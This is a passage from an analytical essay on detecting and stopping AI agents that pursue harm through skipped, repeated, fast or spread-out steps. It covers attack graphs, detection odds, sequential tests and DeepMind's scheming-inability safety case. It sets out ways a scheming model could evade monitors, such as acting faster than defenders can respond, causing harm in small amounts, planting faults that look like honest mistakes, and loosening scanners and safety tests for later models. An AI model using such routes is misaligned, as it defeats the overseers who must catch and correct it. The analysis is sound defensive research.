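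- D: The agent has fooled a reviewer into approving the change.
- E: The agent holds release permission that a developer gave it.
- F: The release server has accepted the change.
- G: The change has corrupted the payment records.

The agent can reach G by three routes:

1. A → B → C → F → G
2. A → B → D → F → G
3. A → E → F → G

The route through C looks most like a kill chain, with scouting, then a theft, then the harmful act. On the route through E, the agent doesn't need B because its release tool handles the details. The next table shows what happens when the company blocks different nodes. It leaves out A, since blocking it would mean not using the agent, and G, which is the harm itself.

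| What the company blocks | Routes still open |
|---|---|
| B | Through E |
| C | Through D and through E |
| D | Through C and through E |
| E | Through C and through D |
| B and E | None |
| F | None |

Only F is a cut point, meaning a step where one block stops the attack. A company could protect its reviewers' credentials perfectly and still suffer the harm, because the agent could fool a reviewer or use the permission it already had. If the routes through D and E did not exist, B and C would be cut points too.

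Blocking F is harder than it looks because every legitimate update also passes through the release server. The company can't close the server, so it needs a check there that separates harmful changes from harmless ones, and a check that sometimes makes mistakes would block F only partially. An alarm at F would also leave little time to respond, though it would cover every route. An alarm at B would go off sooner but miss the route through E. Pols advises concentrating on phases that attackers need, even late ones, which favors F.

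If the company can't guard F, the smallest alternative in the table is to block B and E together. But B is a piece of knowledge, and stopping the agent from scouting is not enough to block it, because someone might paste the release manual into the agent's instructions. If the company can't block B, it has to block C, D and E.

All of this depends on the graph being complete. If the agent also had a maintenance account that could write directly to the payment records, F would no longer be a cut point, even if the check there worked perfectly. Schneier recommends having someone else check a finished tree for missing attacks, and admits that there is always a chance of forgetting one. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, describes how an expert hazard review of a fertilizer plant produced 436 recommended actions but missed a requirement for one valve that later contributed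 to a hydrogen fire.

### Larger graphs and recorded attacks

An attack graph with seven nodes is easy to check by eye, but the graph of a real network is not. Jha and colleagues built software that generates one from a description of the network. The researchers specify what must be true before each attack step and what becomes true afterward, and the software finds every sequence that reaches the intruder's goal. Their first example has two target machines and the four kinds of attack step. After they added two more machines, four more kinds of step and some other details, the graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges.

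Jha and colleagues call a set of attack steps "critical" if every path to the goal uses at least one of them. A cut point is a critical set with a single member. Software can easily check whether blocking a proposed set of steps is enough by deleting them and testing whether the goal is still reachable. But they show that finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Their shortcut repeatedly removes the step used by the most remaining attacks. In the payment example with F off limits, this would pick B and then E.

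Their smaller network also shows that a block can be useful without being at a cut point. The intruder needs three of the network's four kinds of attack step, so blocking any one of those three would stop the attack. The fourth exploits a flaw in a remote login service. If the defender fixes that flaw, the intruder can still reach the goal, but not without setting off an alarm.

Attack graphs describe what an intruder could do, while *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) presents a model for recording what intruders actually did. The model describes each event by four main features: the adversary, the capability used, the infrastructure it ran over, and the victim. Analysts connect the events into "activity threads", with an arrow wherever one event led to another. They label each arrow with their confidence in the link, whether it is necessary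 or optional, whether it is established or hypothetical, and what the earlier event provided to the later one.

In their example, an intruder emails malware to network administrators at a company called Gadgets Inc., and one of them opens it. The intruder uses that administrator's computer to search the web and pick a second target, Interesting Research Inc., then sends its chief research officer a malicious email from the administrator's account. In kill chain terms, the attack has gone from command and control back to reconnaissance, against a different victim. An analyst at the second company would see an email from a real person elsewhere but none of the preparation, much like a defender who watches only one instance of a spread-out attack.

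The analysts can still reason backward. The web search would not have revealed the officer's email address and role, so Caltagirone and colleagues hypothesize that the intruder looked in the administrator's contact list. They suggest checking the computer's logs for evidence. This inference depends on a prerequisite, since the intruder had to get the address somewhere, but it doesn't require the phases to follow a fixed sequence.

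Caltagirone and colleagues take it as an axiom that every malicious activity has at least two phases, which the attacker must complete in succession. Yet they also accept that no known set of phases fits all malicious activity, and they let analysts include phases that a particular attack may not need. They require only that an attacker identify a victim and then act, which is probably true of nearly every attack but doesn't help a defender much.

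### Harm without a sequence of events

Trees and graphs still assume that harm comes from a series of identifiable steps. Leveson thinks many accidents don't fit this assumption. She describes a chemical reactor in England whose computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control as it was. One day, after the catalyst had gone in, the computer had only just begun to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It therefore held the water flow at a low rate. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air, even though every component had worked as specified.

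Leveson also argues that event chains are partly a matter of choice. The starting point is arbitrary because an investigator can always add an earlier event, and many of the links are arbitrary too. In 1995 a pilot approaching Cali, Colombia, typed "R" instead of "ROZO" into the navigation system, and the plane turned toward mountains and crashed. She lists seven explanations that connect the pilot's plan to his mistake, from skipped verification by the crew to the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. All seven fit the same two events but suggest quite different remedies.

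Her alternative, called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person or a machine, acts on a model of the process it manages and updates that model from feedback. Safety depends on keeping the process within certain limits, such as a maximum pressure. Control can fail because the feedback is missing, the model is out of date, or the action comes too late. An analyst using STAMP looks for these weaknesses without first having to decide which event comes next.

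A 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, shows what this adds. Leveson still finds a sequence useful for describing what happened, and begins with nine events in order, from a maintenance stop to a fire. But the sequence doesn't explain why the operators kept heating a reactor that was about to explode. They and the plant's designers believed that the catalyst could not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid used to warm it. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. A routine check for changes in the catalyst could have warned the company even with no sign that an accident was under way.

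Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply this approach to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. (STPA is the hazard analysis method based on STAMP.) They consider a human controller overseeing a system that contains an AI, and ask how each part of the loop could fail. The controller might underestimate the AI's abilities, react too slowly, or refuse to shut it down because the organization depends on it. Regulators might relax a safety rule after a period without incidents that was due more to luck than to safety. Such weaknesses can build up for years until an event exposes several at once. Barrett and colleagues also prefer to work backward from a hazard to its causes, partly because a cause and the hazard can occur at the same time.

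Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, concludes that STPA can identify causes of hazards that a less structured analysis may miss, and suggests using it alongside capability thresholds and model tests. This finding doesn't show that using STPA makes systems safer.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they analyze only one simple control loop while the system is in use, and that they leave out interactions between AI agents. A strategy spread over many instances therefore falls mostly outside their scope. They also leave open whether the approach would work for AI systems much more capable than people.

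Leveson says that STPA can find both deliberate and accidental causes of loss, which is useful when nobody knows whether an AI system is scheming or just badly designed. But a scheming system, unlike a catalyst, might look for another weakness after an engineer fixes the first one, so the defender still needs a graph of the alternative routes. In the payment example, the graph shows that the release server is the place for a check. An analyst studying the control loop would ask whether the person doing that check still reads the changes carefully after approving several hundred harmless ones.

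## How the odds of detection change when steps are skipped, repeated or spread out

A staged attack gives the defender several chances to detect it. Even if each chance is small, the overall probability of detection can be high. Some non-sequential strategies remove most of that advantage, while others barely affect it. The probabilities below are illustrations, not estimates for any real system, unless a named study measured them.

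### Seven weak alarms

Suppose an attack has n steps, and the defender has a chance d₁ of noticing the first, d₂ of noticing the second, and so on up to dₙ. The chance of missing the first step is 1 − d₁. If the alarms are independent, so that missing one step makes missing another no more or less likely, the chance of missing every step is the product of the separate chances. The defender therefore notices at least one step with probability

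1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…(1 − dₙ)

If a defender has a 30% chance of detecting each step of an attack, they will detect at least one step in about 92% of seven-step attacks. That falls to about 66% if the attack has only three steps, and to 30% if it has one.

Changing the order of the steps doesn't change the product, so an attacker who steals credentials before exploring the network is as likely to set off an alarm somewhere as one who steals them afterward. This weakens the objection that real attackers go through phases out of order, at least when each alarm works independently and there is still time to respond.

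Skipping a step lowers the odds of detection by an amount that depends on how likely the defender was to notice that step. Suppose an attack has seven steps, and the defender has an 80% chance of noticing one of them and a 10% chance of noticing each of the other six. The defender then catches 89% of attacks. Skipping a poorly watched step reduces this only to 88%, but skipping the well-watched step reduces it to 47%.

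A step that someone else has supplied counts as skipped in this calculation because there is no attempt for the defender to notice, even though the attack still depends on that step. Preparation merged with ordinary work still counts as a step, but with a lower chance of detection.

### Alarms that fail together

Estimates of detection odds depend heavily on whether failures are assumed to be independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, a 2025 paper on layered safety techniques, illustrates this with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If all ten must fail for harm to occur and their failures are independent, the chance of harm is one in ten billion. Nobody should believe a figure like that without good evidence that the failures are unrelated.

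A shared blind spot limits how much adding alarms can help. Suppose there is a 20% chance that all seven alarms fail together, perhaps because they read the same log and the agent can avoid writing to it. Otherwise they work independently, as before. The chance of detection is then 80% of 92%, or about 73%, and adding more alarms of the same kind can never raise it above 80%.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this effect in programs that check an AI agent's actions before they run. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their misses had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. A judge paired with a fixed list of rules did much better. The rules missed 13.4% on their own, and the pair missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their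 misses were independent.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers, ln P ÷ ln g, where P is the share of cases that every layer missed and g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. The two judges were equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers, and the rules plus a judge to about 2.1. A layer's own score poorly predicted how much it added to the other layers. Extra rules for cloud computing reduced the rule list's misses by 20% under stricter scoring, but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed.

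This is encouraging for defenders who mix different kinds of checks. But nobody in Yang's test was trying to evade the checks, and someone who knew the rules could word a harmful action to evade every one of them. Even without such an opponent, the rules missed more than half of the harmful actions in a set from domains they weren't written for.

Shared failures are an old problem in software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a 2026 paper on AI-run software development, cites an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. People with similar training had made similar mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem.

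Language models may be worse in this respect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. These results come from exam questions rather than attacks, so they don't show how often two monitors will miss the same sabotage. But they do mean that adding a second model from another company is a weak reason to expect the two monitors to fail independently.

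### Alarms that arrive too late

The formula also counts every alarm equally, including one that goes off after the damage is done. Physical security analysts dealt with this problem decades ago. *The Outsider Interruption Algorithm* (Snell and Bingham) describes software from Sandia National Laboratories that finds weak routes into a nuclear facility. The software adds up the chances of detection along a route only as far as the "critical detection point", the last place where an alarm would still let guards arrive in time. It also allows for routes that skip layers of security, such as a tunnel from outside the fence into the room with the plutonium.

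The same rule applies to the seven alarms. Suppose each step takes an hour, each alarm goes off at the start of its step or not at all, and the defender needs three hours to respond. Only the first five alarms leave enough time, so the chance of timely detection is 83%, not 92%. Working faster lowers the chance further, even if the attacker skips no steps and avoids no alarms. At half an hour a step, only the first two alarms leave enough time, and the chance drops to 51%. At ten minutes a step, the whole attack takes 70 minutes, and the chance is zero.

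Something similar has happened in ordinary cybercrime, where one group often breaks in and hands its access to another. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of investigations by Google's security company Mandiant, reports that the median time before the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the original break-in. A defender who treats the break-in as an early warning now has almost no time to act on it, even though the two events still come in the same order.

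Monitors can also raise an alarm too early. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a monitor credit only if its first flag comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and no later than the action that completes the goal. They tested transcripts in which a user splits a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. Monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged most of the harmful transcripts, but their first flag fell inside this window only 33–50% of the time. Nearly all the misplaced flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

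Whether an early flag is a mistake depends on what the defender does with it. Stopping the agent at the first odd-looking step would interrupt a lot of legitimate work. Watching the rest of the session more closely is much less disruptive, and an early flag could be well suited to that.

### Repeated attempts

Repetition seems to favor the defender. If the defender has an independent 15% chance of noticing each attempt, the chance of noticing at least one of twenty is 1 − 0.85²⁰, or 96%. Anthropic makes a version of this argument about its own models.

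But the attacker may succeed before the twentieth attempt. Suppose each attempt also has an independent 5% chance of succeeding, and the attempts continue until the defender notices one or one succeeds. On any attempt there is a 15% chance of detection and a 4.25% chance of an unnoticed success (5% of the remaining 85%). Detection comes no later than the first success with probability

0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.0425) = 0.78

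The chance of detecting the AI no later than its first success is therefore about 78%, not 96%. In about 4% of cases, detection and success come on the same attempt, when it may be too late to prevent anything. Counting only detection before success, the figure is 74%. The first detection or success takes five attempts on average, so the twentieth attempt hardly matters.

When the chances of detection and success on each attempt are both small, the result depends mainly on the ratio between them. If an attacker makes each attempt ten times harder to notice but also ten times less likely to succeed, the defender still wins about 75% of the time, though losing the other quarter is terrible if the harm is very severe. Caution helps the attacker only if it reduces the chance of detection by a larger factor than the chance of success.

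The calculation also assumes that each attempt gives the defender an independent chance of detection. If there is a 20% chance that the monitor can't recognize this kind of attempt at all, further attempts don't improve the odds of detection in those cases. The overall chance of detection then falls from 96% to 77%, even before allowing for the chance that an attempt succeeds.

### Harm in small amounts

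Some strategies never involve a single act large enough to detect. *Preventive and protective measures against insider threats* (2020), guidance from the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, describes an employee who steals nuclear material over a long period in amounts too small for the measuring equipment to register. An AI system could similarly give slightly worse advice in thousands of conversations. The best chance of detecting such a strategy is to compare the combined result with what it should have been.

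Suppose each act shifts a measured outcome by 0.05 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical variation between ordinary cases. No single case will look odd. Averaging n independent cases reduces the random variation by a factor of √n, so the shift equals 0.05 × √n standard deviations of the average. It takes 6,400 cases for the shift to reach four standard deviations, a level that chance alone would exceed about once in 32,000 tries.

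By then all 6,400 acts have had their effect. Even then, the defender has only a roughly even chance of having seen the signal, because 6,400 acts is the point at which its expected size reaches four standard deviations. If the shift per act is half as large, the defender needs four times as many acts, or 25,600. With the original shift, a defender who doesn't know the normal average and has to estimate it from an equally large comparison group needs 12,800 cases in each group.

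The cause of a real harm can be hard to identify. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses the example of someone who becomes more isolated while using an AI assistant. The assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the person may have turned to it because they were isolated, or both. More data of the same kind won't settle which. The defender has to think of measuring isolation in the first place, and then needs a suitable comparison.

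### Adding up evidence over time

A defender doesn't have to choose a sample size in advance. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, updates a score after every observation and stops once the score reaches an upper or lower threshold.

Suppose a warning sign appears in 10% of sessions with a well-behaved agent and 30% of sessions with a misbehaving one. The sign is three times as likely if the agent is misbehaving, so a session with it adds ln 3, or 1.10, to the score. A session without it is less likely if the agent is misbehaving (70% against 90%), so it subtracts 0.25. If the defender wants at most about a 0.1% chance of accusing a good agent and a 10% chance of clearing a bad one, Wald's formulas give an upper limit of about 6.8 and a lower limit of about −2.3.

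Wald's test assumes that the agent has been either good or bad from the beginning. An agent that behaves well for months and then changes would pass long before it did anything wrong. In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page proposed a method for this problem, known as CUSUM, for "cumulative sum". It uses the same additions and subtractions but never lets the score fall below zero:

new score = max(0, old score + evidence from the latest session)

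The defender raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. A long record of good behavior can't offset later changes in the score and hide them.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. *Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy* (2025) gives the standard rule that a threshold of ln γ keeps the average time between false alarms to at least γ observations. For an average of at most one false alarm per 1,000 sessions, the threshold is about 6.9. The misbehaving agent adds about 0.15 per session on average, so it takes roughly 45 sessions to reach it. Reducing false alarms another thousandfold, to one per million sessions, only doubles the threshold and the delay, which favors the defender.

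Weak signals take much longer to detect. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which applies CUSUM to the reasoning of language models, notes that the detection delay shrinks as the difference between normal and changed behavior grows. If the misbehaving agent shows the warning sign in 12% of sessions instead of 30%, the delay at the lower threshold grows from 45 sessions to around 3,000. For the shift of 0.05 standard deviations, the delay would be roughly 5,000 acts.

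A better test can't remove this delay. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) recounts George Moustakides's proof that CUSUM is exactly optimal under a standard measure of worst-case delay. The proof applies when the defender knows what the data look like before and after the change, but against a new strategy the defender has to guess what they will look like afterward.

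Adding up evidence seems to help in practice. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, a 2026 study of when a language model starts making things up, compared the delays of several detectors set to the same rate of false alarms. Adding up evidence shortened the delay by an average of 3.4 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the best-studied combination had a delay of about 12 tokens.

Detection also depends on which sessions the defender scores together. If 45 instances of a model each run one suspicious session and the defender keeps a separate score for each instance, no score exceeds 1.1. A single score for the whole group could reach the threshold. But pooling thousands of unrelated, harmless instances with a few bad ones would dilute the signal, so it helps to know which instances might be working together.

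### When almost every alarm is false

So far the defender's main problem has been missing an attack. For rare attacks, false alarms are often a bigger problem. If π is the share of sessions that are bad, s the chance of flagging a bad session and f the chance of flagging a harmless one, then the share of alarms that are true is

πs ÷ (πs + (1 − π)f)

Suppose one session in 100,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 90% of bad sessions while flagging only 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million sessions, the monitor catches nine of the ten bad ones. It also flags about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the sessions it flags are bad.

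*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through this problem for a small computer network with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion could flag only one in 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alarms were to be true. If it flagged one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be true. Axelsson cites studies of power stations and factories suggesting that operators stop trusting an alarm when only about half of its warnings are false.

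Tests of AI monitors tend to hide the problem of false alarms because they contain so many attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16–86% of the test samples. They calculated that if 2% of sessions contained an attack, one of their own detectors would raise 12.2 false alarms for every true one, despite a respectable score on the usual measure of how well it ranks bad sessions above good ones. Serious sabotage would hopefully be far rarer than 2%.

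The chance of a false alarm grows over a long session, as does the chance of detection. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector for agents that leak information, with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% per action. If false alarms were independent, about 69% of episodes would contain at least one. The actual figure was 59%, because false alarms clustered in the same episodes. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) accounts for this buildup by defining the false alarm rate as the chance that the monitor flags a safe sequence at any point.

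A monitor can be useful even when few of its alarms are true. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alarm, the thousand or so in the example would take about 170 hours, roughly a month's work for one person. A company might gladly spend that time to catch nine attempts at serious sabotage. But it has to plan for the work, and the analyst has to read the last hundred alarms as carefully as the first. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends choosing a threshold based on how many alarms the staff can handle.

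### Requiring several signs

A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for several linked signs, such as a search for credentials followed by an unusual login and a large upload. Suppose each of three steps leaves a sign that the monitor catches 90% of the time, and each sign also appears by accident in 0.1% of harmless sessions. If all these chances are independent, three possible rules perform as follows.

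| When the monitor raises an alarm | Catches an attack with all three steps | Catches an attack that skips one step | Catches an attack that skips two steps | False alarms per million harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At any one sign | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | About 3,000 |
| At any two signs | 97% | 81% | 0.2% | 3 |
| Only at all three signs | 73% | 0.1% | Almost never | 0.001 |

Waiting for all three signs almost eliminates false alarms, and it works fairly well as long as every attack follows the expected route. An attack that skips one step would almost never be detected. The defender would have no obvious reason to suspect the misses, because nearly every alarm would still be correct.

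Raising an alarm on any two signs is a much better compromise in this example. It produces three false alarms per million sessions and still catches most attacks that skip a step. Requiring the signs to appear in a particular order would lose some of that benefit, because an attacker could then escape detection by reordering the steps. When the signs count in any order, reordering alone doesn't reduce the chance of an alarm.

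The table probably understates the false alarms from rules that combine signs, because harmless work can produce several signs together. An engineer moving a database, for example, may look up credentials, log in from a new machine and upload a large file within an hour. If a second sign appears in 10% of the harmless sessions that already have one, the any-two rule raises about 300 false alarms per million sessions instead of three, which is still a tenth as many as the any-one rule raises.

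No detection rule that relies on combinations of signs works well against an attack that leaves only one. To catch such an attack, the defender has to act on a single alarm and accept that some will be false. This is easiest to justify at a cut point, which every route to the harm has to pass through.

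## Safety arguments that rest on a missing ability

A developer doesn't need an alarm at a cut point if the AI system can't get past it. In a safety case, the developer supports this claim with an inability argument, which is that the harm requires some ability, tests show that the model lacks it, and so the model cannot cause the harm.

This reasoning assumes only that the model needs the ability before it can cause the harm. If that is true, it makes no difference whether the model would use the ability first or last, in one session or over a thousand. An inability argument should therefore hold up better against non-sequential strategies than a monitor that looks for early signs. But the ability has to be missing from everything the model can draw on, because a tool, a document or another model might supply it. A test also shows only that the ability was missing on the day of the test,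 and it doesn't block a route to harm the way revoking a password does.

### The 2024 template

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, sketched how a developer could argue that a model won't cause a catastrophe by scheming. They split the risk into three factors:

P(unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(causes the outcome, if it schemes)

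A "scheming inability" argument is meant to show that the first factor is close to zero. A "harm inability" argument addresses the last factor and is meant to show that a scheming model couldn't do enough damage even if nobody tried to stop it. A "harm control" argument addresses the same factor, but relies on safeguards to stop a model that could otherwise do that damage. Balesni and colleagues used arguments about the middle factor only as support, because they thought the science of alignment was too young to be the main basis for a safety case.

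To make either inability argument, evaluators map the abilities that harm would need and how those abilities depend on each other. They then write test tasks for each ability, run them and combine the results. The conclusion holds only if the map is complete, the tasks cover it and resemble real use, and the testers got the model to perform at its best. Balesni and colleagues say that there is no agreed way to check that the map is complete, and that evaluators usually don't draw such a map.

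They assume that a model can cause harm by scheming only if it can come up with scheming as a strategy, but they also found a weakness in this assumption. A malicious person or another AI system could train a model to plant vulnerabilities in code even if the model could never have devised such a plan.

### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a scheming inability case for a real model, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. The model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's most capable, and the case concerned its use inside the company. It turned on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight. Situational awareness is the ability to work out relevant details of one's own deployment and use them. The argument had three premises:

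1. A misaligned model needs at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. Phuong and colleagues based this on expert opinion.
2. It also needs the stealth of a top human. Ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, and the case assumed that oversight of AI agents would be at least as strong and work as well.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, according to tests.

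If the first two premises are true, showing that the model lacks one of the two abilities is enough for the safety case. Phuong and colleagues meant the case to cover the tested model and its immediate successors for about four months.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, gives the results of the 11 situational awareness challenges. Most required the model to notice that something in its own setup was restricting it, and to change it. To write an angry email, for example, it might have to find and turn off a filter for swear words. The model failed eight of the challenges in all 50 trials. Its highest success rate was 42%, on a challenge where it had to give itself access to more tools.

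In the five stealth challenges, the model had to pursue a devious aim without arousing suspicion. In one, it worked in customer support and could resolve more tickets by breaking company rules, as long as an overseer didn't catch it. Its success rate was low on three of the challenges, but about 44% on "Decision Sabotage" and 35% on "Oversight Pattern", which Google compared to human performance.

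So the case depended mostly on the model's limited situational awareness. Elsewhere in the technical report, Google also attributes the low risk of severe harm to this limitation.

A score of zero out of 50 is also weaker evidence of inability than it sounds. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would score zero in about 60% of such tests, yet it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. Someone might notice the 990 or so failures, but the developer would then be relying on monitoring again rather than on the model's inability.

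### Six reviewers, four person-months

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review by six people who each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. The evaluation group METR has done similar reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, but these six reviewers had little contact with DeepMind. They tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the confirmation bias of the people who wrote the case. Much of their review is a list of defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a claim if true.

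The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard. That is a little hard on a research paper. They credit DeepMind with an unusually clear argument, and many of the defeaters came from DeepMind's own list. Phuong and colleagues had noted, for instance, that an AI agent might act too fast for its overseers, or that a company might cut back on oversight to save money. The reviewers object that DeepMind left these doubts open without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why it was acceptable.

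The reviewers' criticism of the awareness tests is more serious. Nine of the 11 challenges check whether a model notices that it has to edit a configuration file, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. A model could also fail them because it lacks persistence or skill with tools, rather than awareness. The reviewers conclude that the results moderately support the narrow claim that the model doesn't reliably perform these particular tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the awareness that would matter in deployment.

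The premise about stealth has a different problem, which is that how much stealth a model needs depends on how closely people watch it. The reviewers touch on this when they ask whether the case is really about inability or control. If engineers get used to approving AI-written code after a glance, a model needs less stealth than before, and retesting it would not reveal this because its abilities haven't changed.

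The reviewers recommend showing that both abilities are missing. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that severe harm requires awareness and 90% sure that it requires stealth. If only one ability is missing, there is a 10% chance that severe harm doesn't require it. If both are missing and the two doubts are independent, there is a 1% chance that severe harm requires neither.

But some routes to harm avoid both requirements. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, an engineer gives a coding agent too much access. The agent changes some settings, the automated checks pass, a colleague approves the change, and Google Cloud later fails for airlines and hospitals. The agent only needs to be able to write code. Whether this scenario counts against DeepMind's argument depends on how broadly one reads its claim. In the diagram of the argument, the claim is that the model could not cause severe harm "even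 if it was misaligned", while the text mostly discusses harm through scheming.

### One accepted change

The reviewers challenged the premise about stealth by looking for people who had caused severe harm under ordinary oversight without hiding anything. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and, by one estimate, cost the UK alone up to £2.3 billion. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. The reviewers attribute the harm in both cases to access to a privileged system and the failure of ordinary controls.

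A defender of DeepMind's case could reply that these were accidents, which don't show what a saboteur could do on purpose, repeatedly and unnoticed. This reply has some merit, since companies ship huge numbers of updates and very few do this much damage. An accident can happen through bad luck alone, but a saboteur would have to find a fault that passes every check and then spreads. Investigators would also trace a large outage back to the change that caused it, so the saboteur might never get a second chance.

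For harm that arrives all at once, though, one chance is enough. The saboteur only has to avoid suspicion until the update goes out, which takes much less stealth than a long covert campaign. Failed attempts may also carry little risk, because a reviewer who finds a planted fault that looks like an honest mistake will probably just fix it. If reviewers catch 99% of such faults and never suspect a motive, a model that plants 100 of them has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The earlier calculation for repeated attempts gave the defender better odds because it assumed that the first detection would end the attack.

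The reply works better for harm that builds up. DeepMind considered sabotage of research and people's decisions as well as code. To ruin a company's safety research, a model might have to misreport results for months to people who check them. Neither accident provides evidence about how long a model could do that without being caught.

The examples may also be too small to count as severe harm. The reviewers set their own threshold at $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital's loss was well below $1 billion. DeepMind had elsewhere reserved the term for incidents that "significantly harm humanity", which arguably excludes a recoverable computer outage. On this evidence, the claim that severe harm requires stealth at the level of top humans is wrong for billion-dollar outages and unproven for anything worse.

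### Awareness from the context

Situational awareness was the ability Gemini 2.5 Pro most clearly lacked, and it is also the easiest for someone else to supply. An agent's instructions might include which of its actions people review, a document it retrieves might describe the company's network, and notes from earlier sessions might record what worked. An agent with a broad-access service account may not need to discover much.

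The awareness tests mostly covered a single session, so they would have missed knowledge that builds up over many. The reviewers describe a deployed system as having 11 components, including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers, and argue that DeepMind tested only the language model at the center. That claim is slightly overstated. DeepMind also gave the model a scaffold (software around the model) to help it reason and plan, though this is a poor substitute for several months of notes about a particular company.

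The reviewers' own main route to severe harm still has stages, and they describe each as building on the last. The first three take a model from routine work to the systems meant to contain it, and the damage comes fourth. The reviewers therefore still accept prerequisites, and even a sequence, but they argue that the model itself has to provide less than DeepMind assumed, because the context can supply some of the awareness and the software that strings actions together can supply some of the stealth. A defender can still try to block this route at one of its stages, for example by keeping agents' accounts away from the systems that monitor them.

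### Weakened defenses for the next model

The reviewers also describe "precursor" pathways, which spread the steps across several model generations. A misaligned model that writes code for its developer might make a security scanner skip certain folders, or loosen the scoring of a safety test. The change is small and passes review. Months later, the developer tests a more capable model against the weakened standard and deploys it.

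The reviewers think the earlier model would probably need situational awareness to do this deliberately. They don't think it would generally need stealth, because there would be too much code for people to check reliably. They rate the plausibility of these pathways as low to moderate, but rising. In another version, which doesn't require misalignment, staff hand more and more work to a model that has earned their trust, until they no longer understand their own safety systems well enough to notice what has gone wrong.

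This is a problem for a developer who writes a separate inability argument for each model. The earlier model might be unable to cause severe harm, and never cause any, while the later one passes its tests only because the earlier one loosened them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) also lists attacks on the infrastructure for safety assurance as a route to harm. A developer could keep its models away from the code that tests their successors, though this gets harder as models write more of the company's code.

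### Will a test register the ability first?

Even a sound inability argument stops holding as models improve. Developers try to deal with this by setting capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they must reassess the risk or add safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" by identifying how a model could cause severe harm and the minimal set of abilities it would need. This assumes that those abilities are prerequisites for the harm. Using the levels as a warning also assumes that tests will detect an ability before a model can do harm with it.

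Google therefore also sets alert thresholds, meant to go off if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. How early they need to go off depends on how fast models improve. Suppose a score of 80 is dangerous, scores rise by five points a month, and the developer tests every four months. An alert at 60 allows for the expected 20 points of growth but not for measurement error. If a new training method then adds 25 points, a model that scored 59, too low to trigger the alert, will be past the danger level by the next test.

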